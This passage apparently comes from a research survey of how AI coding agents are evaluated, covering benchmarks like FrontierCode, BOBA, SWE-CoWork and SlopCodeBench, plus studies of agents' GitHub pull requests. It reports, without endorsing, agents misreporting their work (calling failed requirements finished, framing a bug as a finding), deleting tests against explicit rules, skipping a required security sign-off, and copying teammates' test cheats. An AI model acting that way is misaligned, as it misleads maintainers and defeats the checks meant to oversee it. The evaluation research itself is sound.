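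Version 2.0 followed on 27 October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks, including security fixes and performance work, from 55% more repositories and with 43% more blockers. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in 1.1. Many of the new criteria check thoroughness, such as whether the agent fixes a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. An agent that repaired the month table in `dates.py` but left a faulty copy in another folder would fail such a criterion.

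All eight models that Cognition compared did worse on the new version:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
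| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The top two lost about ten points each, while the others lost between 19 and 27. Models that looked similar on version 1.1 evidently differ a good deal on larger tasks with vaguer instructions. There were already signs of this in September, when SWE-2 nearly tied with Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode but scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4, compared with 55.8% for Fable 5.1.

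SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. Harder tasks are a simpler explanation than Cognition having tuned the model to its own benchmark, because Kimi K3, from which Cognition built SWE-2, lost just as much. Between June and October, the best score on Main rose from 34.3% to 54.6%, but some of that rise may come from the revision of the benchmark rather than from better agents.

### A private benchmark from a company that sells an agent

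Cognition has an interest in the results of a benchmark on which it ranks its competitors. It did publish a version on which its own model does badly, which counts in its favour. But it keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the blockers are fair or the graders accurate. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark, gives the verdict "Not enough info". According to the same page, different models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so each score reflects both the model and its harness.

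Lu and colleagues do not report a human baseline, which would make the scores easier to interpret. If human patches scored 60%, for example, an agent's 45.5% would look rather good. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, and FrontierCode may well be stricter. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged in 80% of tasks, often because reviewers had found cases that the original overlooked. Many of the merged changes might therefore fail the benchmark themselves.

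### Epoch AI's own work as a test

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that Epoch AI held six models to the standard it uses for its staff, and that none met it on any task. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Six older models attempted 11 tasks in an October round of the test, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff graded the results against lists of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output.

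Only part of this work involved software; it also included tasks such as drafting articles. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones such as designing a graphic. The most instructive failure for software work came from a pilot experiment that tested other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might have missed the mistake because the program ran without crashing, but a colleague who knew what the experiment was for could see it.

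The claim that no model met the standard on any task results partly from how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and removing tasks that models can already do tends to leave only those they can't. The study has few tasks, and Hong and colleagues describe none of them as a patch to an existing project, so it is better evidence about unsupervised office and research work than about pull requests.

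### The price of expert judgment

In all three cases, people found faults that the usual tests would have missed, but this kind of work takes a lot of their time. FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took over 6,000 hours, at 40 hours per task. Direct review takes less work to set up, but METR would have to recruit maintainers again for every new model, and its study did not cover the newest models available when it was published. Software can apply written criteria to a new model's patches within days.

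Written criteria cover only the faults their author thought of. A maintainer reading a patch can object to something nobody anticipated, and can also accept an unusual design that turns out to be good. Cognition could find out how much this matters by giving maintainers a random sample of graded patches, mixed with changes their projects merged, and asking for a blind decision on each. The results would show how often maintainers would accept a patch that scored zero, and how often they would request changes to one with a high score.

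## Tests over long sequences of changes and in simulated workplaces

Each merged patch becomes part of the code that later patches build on. Suppose an agent gives the date library the divisible-by-four rule for leap years and nobody notices. A month later a user asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and the agent builds it on the same rule. Meanwhile, a colleague moves the month table to another file while the agent is still editing the old one. Two more users file contradictory requests, one to refuse impossible dates and the other to change them to the nearest real day.

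A SWE-bench task starts from code that people wrote and tested, gives the agent one fixed issue and ends with the first patch. A high resolve rate is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would handle months of work on one project.

### METR's time horizon

One way to get at longer work is to use longer tasks. METR gives agents software tasks that people have also done, records how long the people took, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to that time. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and the curve can be written as

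p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It is measured in human working time, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for such a task. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b)

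Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which gives b ≈ 1. On the same curve, a maintainer who wanted 95% success would have to keep to tasks of about three minutes. A flatter curve widens the gap between the horizons. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and only 27 minutes for 80%, so the agent could do some half-day tasks but still fail one in five that took a person half an hour. Horizons have grown since, and *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) states that agents now sustain tasks that take a professional more than a dozen hours.

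These figures have several weaknesses as a measure of reliability. The human times often come from people who were new to the code. On issues from METR's own repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, so a one-hour horizon may represent only minutes of work for someone who knows the project. Most of the tasks are self-contained and graded automatically, and in METR's later study with maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on SWE-bench fell from 50 minutes to eight. The estimates also become less certain as agents improve, because METR has few tasks that are too long for them. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20.

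The horizon also describes a single task with a clean start. Twelve hours of human work could be one large task or 20 requests of 36 minutes each, and the curve doesn't show how a mistake in one request affects the next.

### Twenty requests in a row

The simplest way to estimate an agent's chance of completing a whole sequence of requests is to multiply its chances of getting each one right. If it gets each of 20 requests right with probability 0.95, and the requests are independent, it gets all of them right with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%.

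That is too pessimistic if the agent can repair earlier mistakes. Let f be the chance that a request breaks sound code and r the chance that a request repairs broken code. After n requests, the code is sound with probability

r / (f + r) + f / (f + r) × (1 − f − r)^n

With f = 0.05 and no repairs, this is the same 36%. With a 10% chance of repair at each request, it rises to 68%. Uneven difficulty also raises the figure. If the agent always succeeds on requests in half of the projects and succeeds 90% of the time on requests in the other half, its average success rate per request is still 95%, but it finishes 56% of the projects without a mistake. However, mistakes can cause further mistakes, which lowers the figure.

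Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how these effects accumulate. They took 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request asks for a change that the developers made, and a language model wrote the description from the developers' tests. The agent gets each request in a new conversation and starts from the code as its earlier work left it. After each request, a separate program runs the hidden tests for every request so far, but the agent is never told the results or that the requests form a chain. Ten models attempted each chain eight times in mini-swe-agent.

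The models completed 95% of the requests when given them one at a time on sound code. When the requests came in chains, the final code passed every test in 51% of attempts. In 39% of attempts, every request succeeded at its own step and no later request broke anything, which is close to the simple estimate. The 12-point difference comes from attempts in which something went wrong but was fixed by the end. A repair chance of about 3.5% per request in the formula above would be enough to produce this difference. The chains also varied in difficulty, with 16% completed by all ten models on their first attempts and another 16% completed by none.

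| Model | Final code passes all tests | No failure on the way | Next request succeeds, no earlier failures | Next request succeeds, three or more earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 96.5% | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 93.9% | 69.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 92.1% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 90.7% | 66.5% |

The last two columns suggest that undetected failures make later requests harder, but the requests that follow a failure may be hard anyway. Cuadron and Gupta therefore gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code, where the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Who wrote the code mattered far less, since agents whose earlier work had passed its tests succeeded on the next request about as often as they did on the developers' code, with an average difference of one point.

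Switching from mini-swe-agent to another harness (Codex CLI, OpenHands or pi) did not help the four models tested. They completed no more chains, often fewer, and mostly failed at the same requests. The models were also poor at finding the mistakes by reading code. When they reviewed finished work, they were right 53% of the time. Some accepted nearly everything, and the stricter ones rejected about half of the correct patches.

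The share of completed chains did rise, from 51% to 59%, when the harness told the agent each time a request failed verification and allowed it one repair. But with these repairs, the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point also rose by 3 to 9 points.

The experiment is deliberately harsh, since the agent keeps no notes and nobody checks its work for 20 requests. Many of the repositories are small, and the requests in a chain do not all have to depend on one another. A team that tries each feature before asking for the next should get better results than these.

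### Code quality as a specification grows

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with an empty folder and has to keep building on its own design, whereas BOBA's chains start from a project that people designed. The benchmark, first published in March, has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific rules throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it. Each specification describes only what the program must do, and the agent never sees the tests.

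Fifteen models ran in their vendors' own harnesses, and none completed a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This measure is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still apply at later ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Without those older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints, and it passed all the tests of explicitly described behaviour at 66.8%.

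Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and every loop. Erosion is the share of the total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose `parse_date` has grown to 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and the library has five small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 3. The weights are 12 × √100 = 120 for `parse_date` and 5 × 3 × √16 = 60 for the rest, so the erosion is 120/180, or 67%.

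Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source Python repositories, while verbosity was 44% in the agents' code and 19% in the repositories. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the human projects. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the model kept adding nearly identical branches and never moved the shared code into a separate function.

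The comparison with human projects is rough, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may change one line, and open-source projects that people still maintain may be better organised than most. But the trend within the agents' own runs does not depend on that comparison. It is also consistent with an experiment with unattended agents at the company HumanLayer, which failed in a similar way according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026).

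When Orlanski and colleagues used a prompt that listed habits to avoid, the code improved, with GPT-5.5's average erosion falling from 49% to 21%. For most models, quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint, and GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints, down from 14.8%.

This result can be reconciled with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that agents' tested code was nearly as easy to build on as people's. An existing project gives the agent a structure to follow, and 20 requests may be too few for clumsy code to cause failures. Neither experiment ran long enough to show when those failures would start.

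*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents over a longer period. Each of its 100 tasks spans an average of 233 days and 71 commits in a real repository, and the agent has to bring the code from the first state to the last over repeated rounds of changes. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, completed more than half. Orlanski and colleagues object that benchmarks built on such histories start from people's design decisions, and that the models may have seen the public code in training. The first objection matters little to a team that wants an agent to maintain an existing project.

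### Requirements held by colleagues

In all these tests the agent receives a written specification, but in a company part of the specification is usually known to other people and not written down. *TheAgentCompany*, an early simulation from 2024, set its tasks in a fictional software start-up with a chat system and colleagues played by language models. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan and colleagues, 2026) is a much more demanding version, with 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages.

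The agent gets a short handoff note and joins an organisation with 26 simulated colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. It has to ask for the missing requirements, resolve contradictions between colleagues' answers and the documents, and write the code. The trade journalist Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the note averages a little over 200 words, the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, the agent has eight hours, and the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files.

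GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only eight and seven of the 101 assignments, respectively. None of the other nine models completed more than one. Missing information was only part of the problem. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but still completed only eight assignments. Probabilities of success multiply within a large assignment, as they do over a chain of changes. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements with probability 0.79 would complete 0.79^10, or about 9%, of such assignments.

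Xuan and colleagues traced individual requirements through the runs of Claude Opus 5.5:

- It usually asked the right person. On average, 93% of its first questions about a work item went to the colleague responsible.
- It obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
- Of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, 56% failed although the agent had known the requirement.
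- It reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of them, or 31%, failed their tests.

The last finding matters most to a maintainer, who might read the handoff note and assume the work is done. Agents also broke explicit rules, changing or deleting test code in 15 of 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests.

Colleagues may also edit the code an agent is working on. In *SWE-Touch*, Vaughan (2026) describes an experiment by Tan, Meng and colleagues in which a simulated user edited the code that the agent was about to change in tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The edits were plausible but conflicted with the agent's work. Across nine models, the resolve rate fell by an average of 7.7 points, and in nearly two-thirds of the failures the agent never detected that the code had changed. A harness could address much of this by checking files for outside edits before each change, but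 that check would not determine whose version to keep.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly run several agents on the same project. These can be sub-agents working for a single parent agent, or agents with separate tasks or separate owners. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more than 600 collaborative coding tasks and found success rates 30% lower when they worked together than when one agent worked alone. The agents sent vague, badly timed and inaccurate messages, and even when they communicated well, they broke their commitments or misjudged what the others were planning.

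*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) turns SWE-bench issues into 250 scenarios for teams of four or five agents. One agent writes the patch, another reviews it, a third approves the files it may change, and a fourth runs the tests and submits it. Some teams have a fifth agent with another role, such as security. Each agent has private documents that the others cannot read.

The strongest team of current models resolved 35.2% of the issues. Among runs where a team completed every required step, 63% to 81% of the patches were wrong, depending on the model. Approval by several agents was therefore poor evidence that a patch worked. The agents saw only a cut-down copy of each repository, typically four files and 116 lines, so some patches may have failed for lack of context rather than poor teamwork.

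The models also reacted differently when the agent responsible for an extra sign-off could not read its records. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually submitted the patch without the sign-off. A company would probably prefer the first failure, at least for a security check.

Cheating may also spread between agents. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, cites a Harvard preprint in which 94% of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. He looked for the same effect in an ordinary repository by planting a test hack that appeared to have been approved and running Claude Code there 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. If the runs were independent, the rule of three puts the rate of copying in that repository below about 1.5%. This does not refute the preprint, because an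 old hack in the code is a different signal from a teammate whose cheat has just been accepted. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in what a team accepts from its agents. Since no run removed the hack, people also have reason to look for such hacks themselves.

### Simulated colleagues and real ones

A single language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all 26 colleagues in SWE-CoWork. According to Cornelißen, the study did not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. Real colleagues might forget the question, confidently give an outdated answer, or explain something the agent never asked about.

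CoworkerBench has the most thorough checks of this kind, although its 100 tasks, drawn from 60 occupations, are mostly ordinary office work. Its simulated colleagues can have goals that conflict with the agent's, and a fixed script controls when they speak up unprompted. A run does not count if any event in the script fails to happen as written. Barres et al. had three different models play the colleagues on 30 tasks, and the choice of model did not significantly change the score of any of the three agents they tested. In 2.9% of the runs they checked, a simulated colleague broke its instructions in a way that could have affected the grade.

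These checks show that the simulation is fairly stable, but not that it is realistic. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that all three models may be more patient and cooperative than people are. They also cite studies in which changing only the simulator did change agents' scores.

Fifty-four professionals also did the simulated workdays and rated their realism at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average agent scored 26 points higher than they did on technical requirements, but only one point higher on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly, a difference that could be due to chance. The professionals were at a disadvantage because they were new to the company and their clock ran at eight times normal speed.

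Results also vary greatly with the simulated workplace. The best agent on CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs and 50% in all three. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of 56 simulated workdays, each with 15 colleagues, while 13 of 18 models scored below 20%. The best score on SWE-CoWork was 8%, but its assignments are far larger, so scores from the three tests cannot be averaged into a general success rate for workplace tasks.

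Real use varies just as much. Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains programming tools. A third of the sessions had at least three user messages, and in those sessions, people moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing and making changes. Three public collections of sessions showed quite different patterns. Titov concludes that no single pattern is realistic for everyone and that benchmark developers should state which kind of use their benchmark imitates.

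Some of the findings depend little on how realistic the simulated colleagues are. GPT-6 Astra completed no more SWE-CoWork assignments when it had every requirement in writing than when it had to ask colleagues for some of them. The tests that showed Claude's reports of finished work were wrong also did not involve the colleagues. The figures on unanswered questions are less reliable, since a real colleague who had promised to reply might have done so without a reminder.

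## Records of agents' pull requests in real repositories

On GitHub, anyone can see whether a project merged an agent's pull request and what happened to the code afterwards. The agents in these records work with real people, and a bad patch can harm people who use the software. But researchers first have to work out which pull requests came from agents.

### Finding agents' work

Agents leave traces that help identify their pull requests. Devin opens pull requests from its own account, `devin-ai-integration[bot]`. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on *branches* (separate lines of development within a repository) whose names start with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. Claude Code adds a *trailer*, a line naming Claude as co-author, to the end of a message. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) searched GitHub for these traces to build AIDev,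 a dataset that many later studies use.

A search like this misses agents that leave no trace. *Agent or Human?* (2026) points out that users can change or switch off the trailers, and *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that trailers can disappear when a project combines the commits of a pull request into one. In the mathematics project behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the formal code, yet only 788 of the 2,778 commits (28.4%) carry an agent's name. The rest appear under people's accounts, partly because early sessions used the login details of the computers they ran on.

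The style of a commit does not reliably show whether an agent or a person wrote it. In *Agent or Human?*, the typical Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the typical human one had 10, and the detectors relied mostly on this difference. But users can ask the agent for shorter messages, and people's own messages have been getting longer.

Labels that mark pull requests as human or agent work can be wrong in either direction. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, checked 200 pull requests labelled as human and estimated that an AI tool had written the code or the description in 5.5% of them. An earlier check of 325 merged pull requests credited to agents found that 6.2% were human work. Such errors usually make the two groups look more alike than they are.

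### The AIDev dataset

The AIDev dataset began with 456,535 pull requests from five agents: Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 *stars*, which are bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like. For this subset, the dataset also includes reviews, comments and edits.

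Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the subset, so an average over all agents mostly describes Codex. The dataset ends on 1 August 2025, when agents were much weaker than those of late 2026. It covers only public code, but companies also use agents in private repositories, where the reviewers, tests and pressure to merge may be quite different.

### Acceptance rates by agent and task

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with about 6,600 human ones from the same projects, all with at least 500 stars. By June 2025 the projects had merged 76.8% of the human pull requests, 65.3% of Codex's and 38.2% of Copilot's. But almost 30% of Copilot's were still open, and some of those may have been merged later, so the first column of the table counts only closed pull requests.

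The second column does the same for 489 Python projects up to November 2025, using data collected for *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026). The last three columns come from *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026), which used the 33,596 pull requests and counted open ones as not merged.

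| Author | Popular projects, June 2025 | Python projects, November 2025 | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | – | – | – | – |
| Codex | 75% | 90% | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 71% | 54% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 62% | 76% | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Copilot | 54% | 69% | 61% | 38% | 42% |
| Devin | 50% | 38% | 71% | 54% | 43% |

Codex ranks first and Devin last in the first two columns, but the order of the other three agents differs. The columns cover different projects and periods, so the table is a poor guide to which agent is best.

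Acceptance rates vary considerably with the type of task. Across all agents, *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports rates of 84.0% for routine chores, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Developers decide which tasks to give an agent, so one that gets mostly documentation will look better than one that gets features. In the first AIDev study, documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests and 7.8% of people's.

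The records also leave out work that never became a pull request. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), pull requests by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code come from the GitHub account of the developer who started the agent. That developer may have discarded several bad attempts and corrected another by hand before submitting it, in which case the acceptance rate reflects the developer's work as well as the agent's.

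*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) matched pull requests made with Claude Code to human ones from the same authors and projects, and found a smaller gap. The projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones.

### Approval and permission to merge

Human pull requests are merged more often than agents' partly because people can merge their own. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Projects merged nearly all the approved pull requests in both groups (95% and 96%). Among those without approval, they merged 61% of the human pull requests, usually because the author did it, and 12% of the agents'.

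These figures imply overall merge rates of about 41% for agents and 80% for people. More than half of that difference comes from pull requests that nobody but the author had approved. The rest comes from a difference in approval, which may not be entirely due to the code. Maintainers of crewAI, an open-source project, merged a deletion under a human author's name, although the same deletion from a bot account never got approval.

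*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at files that configure servers and cloud services. Projects accepted agents' pull requests about as often as human ones when nothing disclosed that an agent was involved, and 6 to 12 percentage points less often when something did. The type of change did not explain the difference. Reviewers may be prejudiced against agents, or developers may check a patch more carefully before submitting it as their own. Prejudice is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted fewer of the agents' patches without being told who had written them.

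Projects may also merge pull requests with very little review. The median time to merge was 18 minutes for Codex's pull requests and 3.9 hours for human ones, and 98.2% of all Codex pull requests in the larger subset have no review comments. However, 75.3% of the human pull requests in Li and colleagues' data also had no recorded review, compared with 58.2% of the agents'.

Among pull requests with a recorded review, a person took part in reviewing 42% of those written by agents and 47% of those written by humans, according to figures in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Only AI agents reviewed the rest. These figures understate human review because some maintainers read a patch without leaving a comment.

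### Reasons for rejection

Many rejections have little to do with the quality of the patch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of the rejected pull requests it assessed. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 unmerged pull requests and found that the most common causes were that reviewers had abandoned the pull request, that it duplicated other work, or that the build or the tests failed. Larger changes were also less likely to be accepted.

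Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined 326 bug-fix pull requests from agents that projects had closed without merging. The main reasons were failing tests and another pull request that had already solved the issue. In the infrastructure study, a review of 60 refused agent pull requests found that only 44 had been meant for merging. Twelve had been replaced by another pull request, and 27 had no recorded reason for refusal.

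An acceptance rate therefore mixes quite different events. If the date library's maintainer closes a correct leap-year patch because a volunteer fixed the bug the day before, the closure counts against the agent as much as the rejection of a wrong patch would. If the maintainer merges the incorrect divisible-by-four patch, the merge counts as a success.

### Repairs within 30 days

To find mistakes that got through, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from the same repositories. All of them date from late 2024 to July 2025. The search for later repairs had two steps:

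1. *Find candidates.* A candidate is a later pull request that the project merged within 30 days, that AIDev labels as a fix, and that edits at least one of the same files. Files that change all the time, such as changelogs, do not count.
2. *Verify them.* Claude Opus 4.8 read each pair of pull requests and decided whether the second repaired the change made by the first. When a person rechecked 60 pairs that the model had called repairs, 54 were correct.

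Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of records, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had a fix that was verified in the second step. A study that counted every later fix to the same files would have found about five times as many repairs.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests only over the period that both groups covered. Of the agent pull requests, 74 of 2,012 (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). Within the 218 repositories that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% interval, 1.10 to 2.39).

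Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of human pull requests needed a later fix, their odds would be 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, and the agents' odds would be 0.111 × 1.62 = 0.18. That corresponds to a chance of 0.18/1.18, or about 15%, with an interval of 11% to 21%. At the rate actually measured for people, the same ratio means about one extra fix for every 70 merged pull requests.

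The real number of repairs is probably higher for both groups. A user of the date library might not try a date from 1900 until a year after the merge, and the repair might be part of a larger change that nobody labelled a fix. The comparison also does not adjust for the type of task, which could account for some of the difference. People's pull requests in AIDev include more chores and build changes than agents' do, and these may need fewer repairs than new features.

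Agents also wrote most of the fixes to their own work. Of 263 verified fixes, 69.6% came from the same agent, 27.4% from a person and 3.0% from another agent or bot. Copilot wrote 95% of the fixes to its own work and Codex 59%. Similarly, people opened 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests.

On average, agents made 87.4% of the commits in each pull request they opened for these repairs, and they made every commit in 76.4% of the pull requests. Both figures exclude Codex because it does not sign its commits. The records also do not show who found the bug, and a repair would count as the agent's even if a developer had found the bug, explained it to the agent and checked the result.

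Most information available at the time of merging was little help in predicting whether a pull request would later need a fix. But among pull requests in the same repository that changed a similar number of files, one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A maintainer could reasonably take a second look at a patch with many commits.

### Bugs, reverts and security flaws over a longer period

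Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as people's lines. But corrective commits, mostly bug fixes, changed or removed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate than people's. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

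Agents' commits also introduced more security problems than people's, as measured by programs that search for known weaknesses. For the same amount of code, agents' commits had 1.14 times as many findings and 1.51 times as many serious ones. These programs can raise false alarms, and they miss flaws that do not match a known pattern.

Light review may be part of the cause. In projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, later commits changed agents' lines at a higher rate relative to human lines, by about 6% for every additional 10 percentage points. This is only an association, and a project that skips review may have other weak habits.

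Other measures are more favourable to agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that 2,275 merged agent pull requests were no more likely to introduce bugs than the same number of human ones. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted *reverts*, in which a project undoes a change completely. Within 90 days, projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate.

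Such results can depend on the choice of method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab analysed 854,139 lines from 215 AIDev repositories in many ways, and applied the designs of five earlier studies to the same data. When a language model classified the later commits, bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at 1.37 times the rate for human-written lines, close to Xia and Miller's figure. When the classification gave priority to keywords in the commit messages, the ratio was 0.68. Neither result was statistically significant.

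Devin's results were especially unstable. A single pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so that pull request could dominate an average. Lines in one project, like benchmark tasks from one repository, are not independent, and treating them as independent greatly overstates the certainty of the results. Across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses that treated lines as independent found that projects changed Devin's code sooner than human code, but only three did after a correction. Copilot's lines, by contrast, lasted longer than human lines in the same projects.

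Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also found that people made 87.7% of all later commits that changed agents' code. Agents make most of the repairs, often fixing their own recent mistakes, but most later commits add features or adapt the code to other changes.

### Projects before and after adopting an agent

Researchers compare projects before and after they adopt an agent to measure effects on a whole project, which comparisons of individual pull requests cannot show. They use similar projects without agents to estimate what would have happened anyway. If a date library's code becomes 20% more complex in the six months after it adopts an agent, while similar libraries without agents become 5% more complex, the estimated effect is about 15 percentage points.

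*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses this design and separates projects that were new to AI tools from those that already used an editor with AI features. It measures code quality with SonarQube, a program that flags suspicious code and scores how hard code is to follow.

| Monthly measure | Change with no earlier AI tool | Change with an earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
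| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already had AI tools thus gained little or no speed from agents, but their code still became more complex. The analysis adjusts for project size, so the added complexity is not simply a result of having more code. The analysis does not show that the software had more bugs, though complex code is generally harder to change safely.

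An earlier study of Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), found that development sped up temporarily, while warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. The pattern was much the same in projects that adopted Cursor before it had an agent feature, so AI-written code may be responsible whether or not an agent writes it.

Comparison projects do not rule out every other explanation. A team might adopt an agent just as it starts a large new feature, which would raise both its output and the complexity of its code. The comparison works best if both groups of projects were developing in the same way before the agent was adopted, but researchers can check this only for the things they measure.

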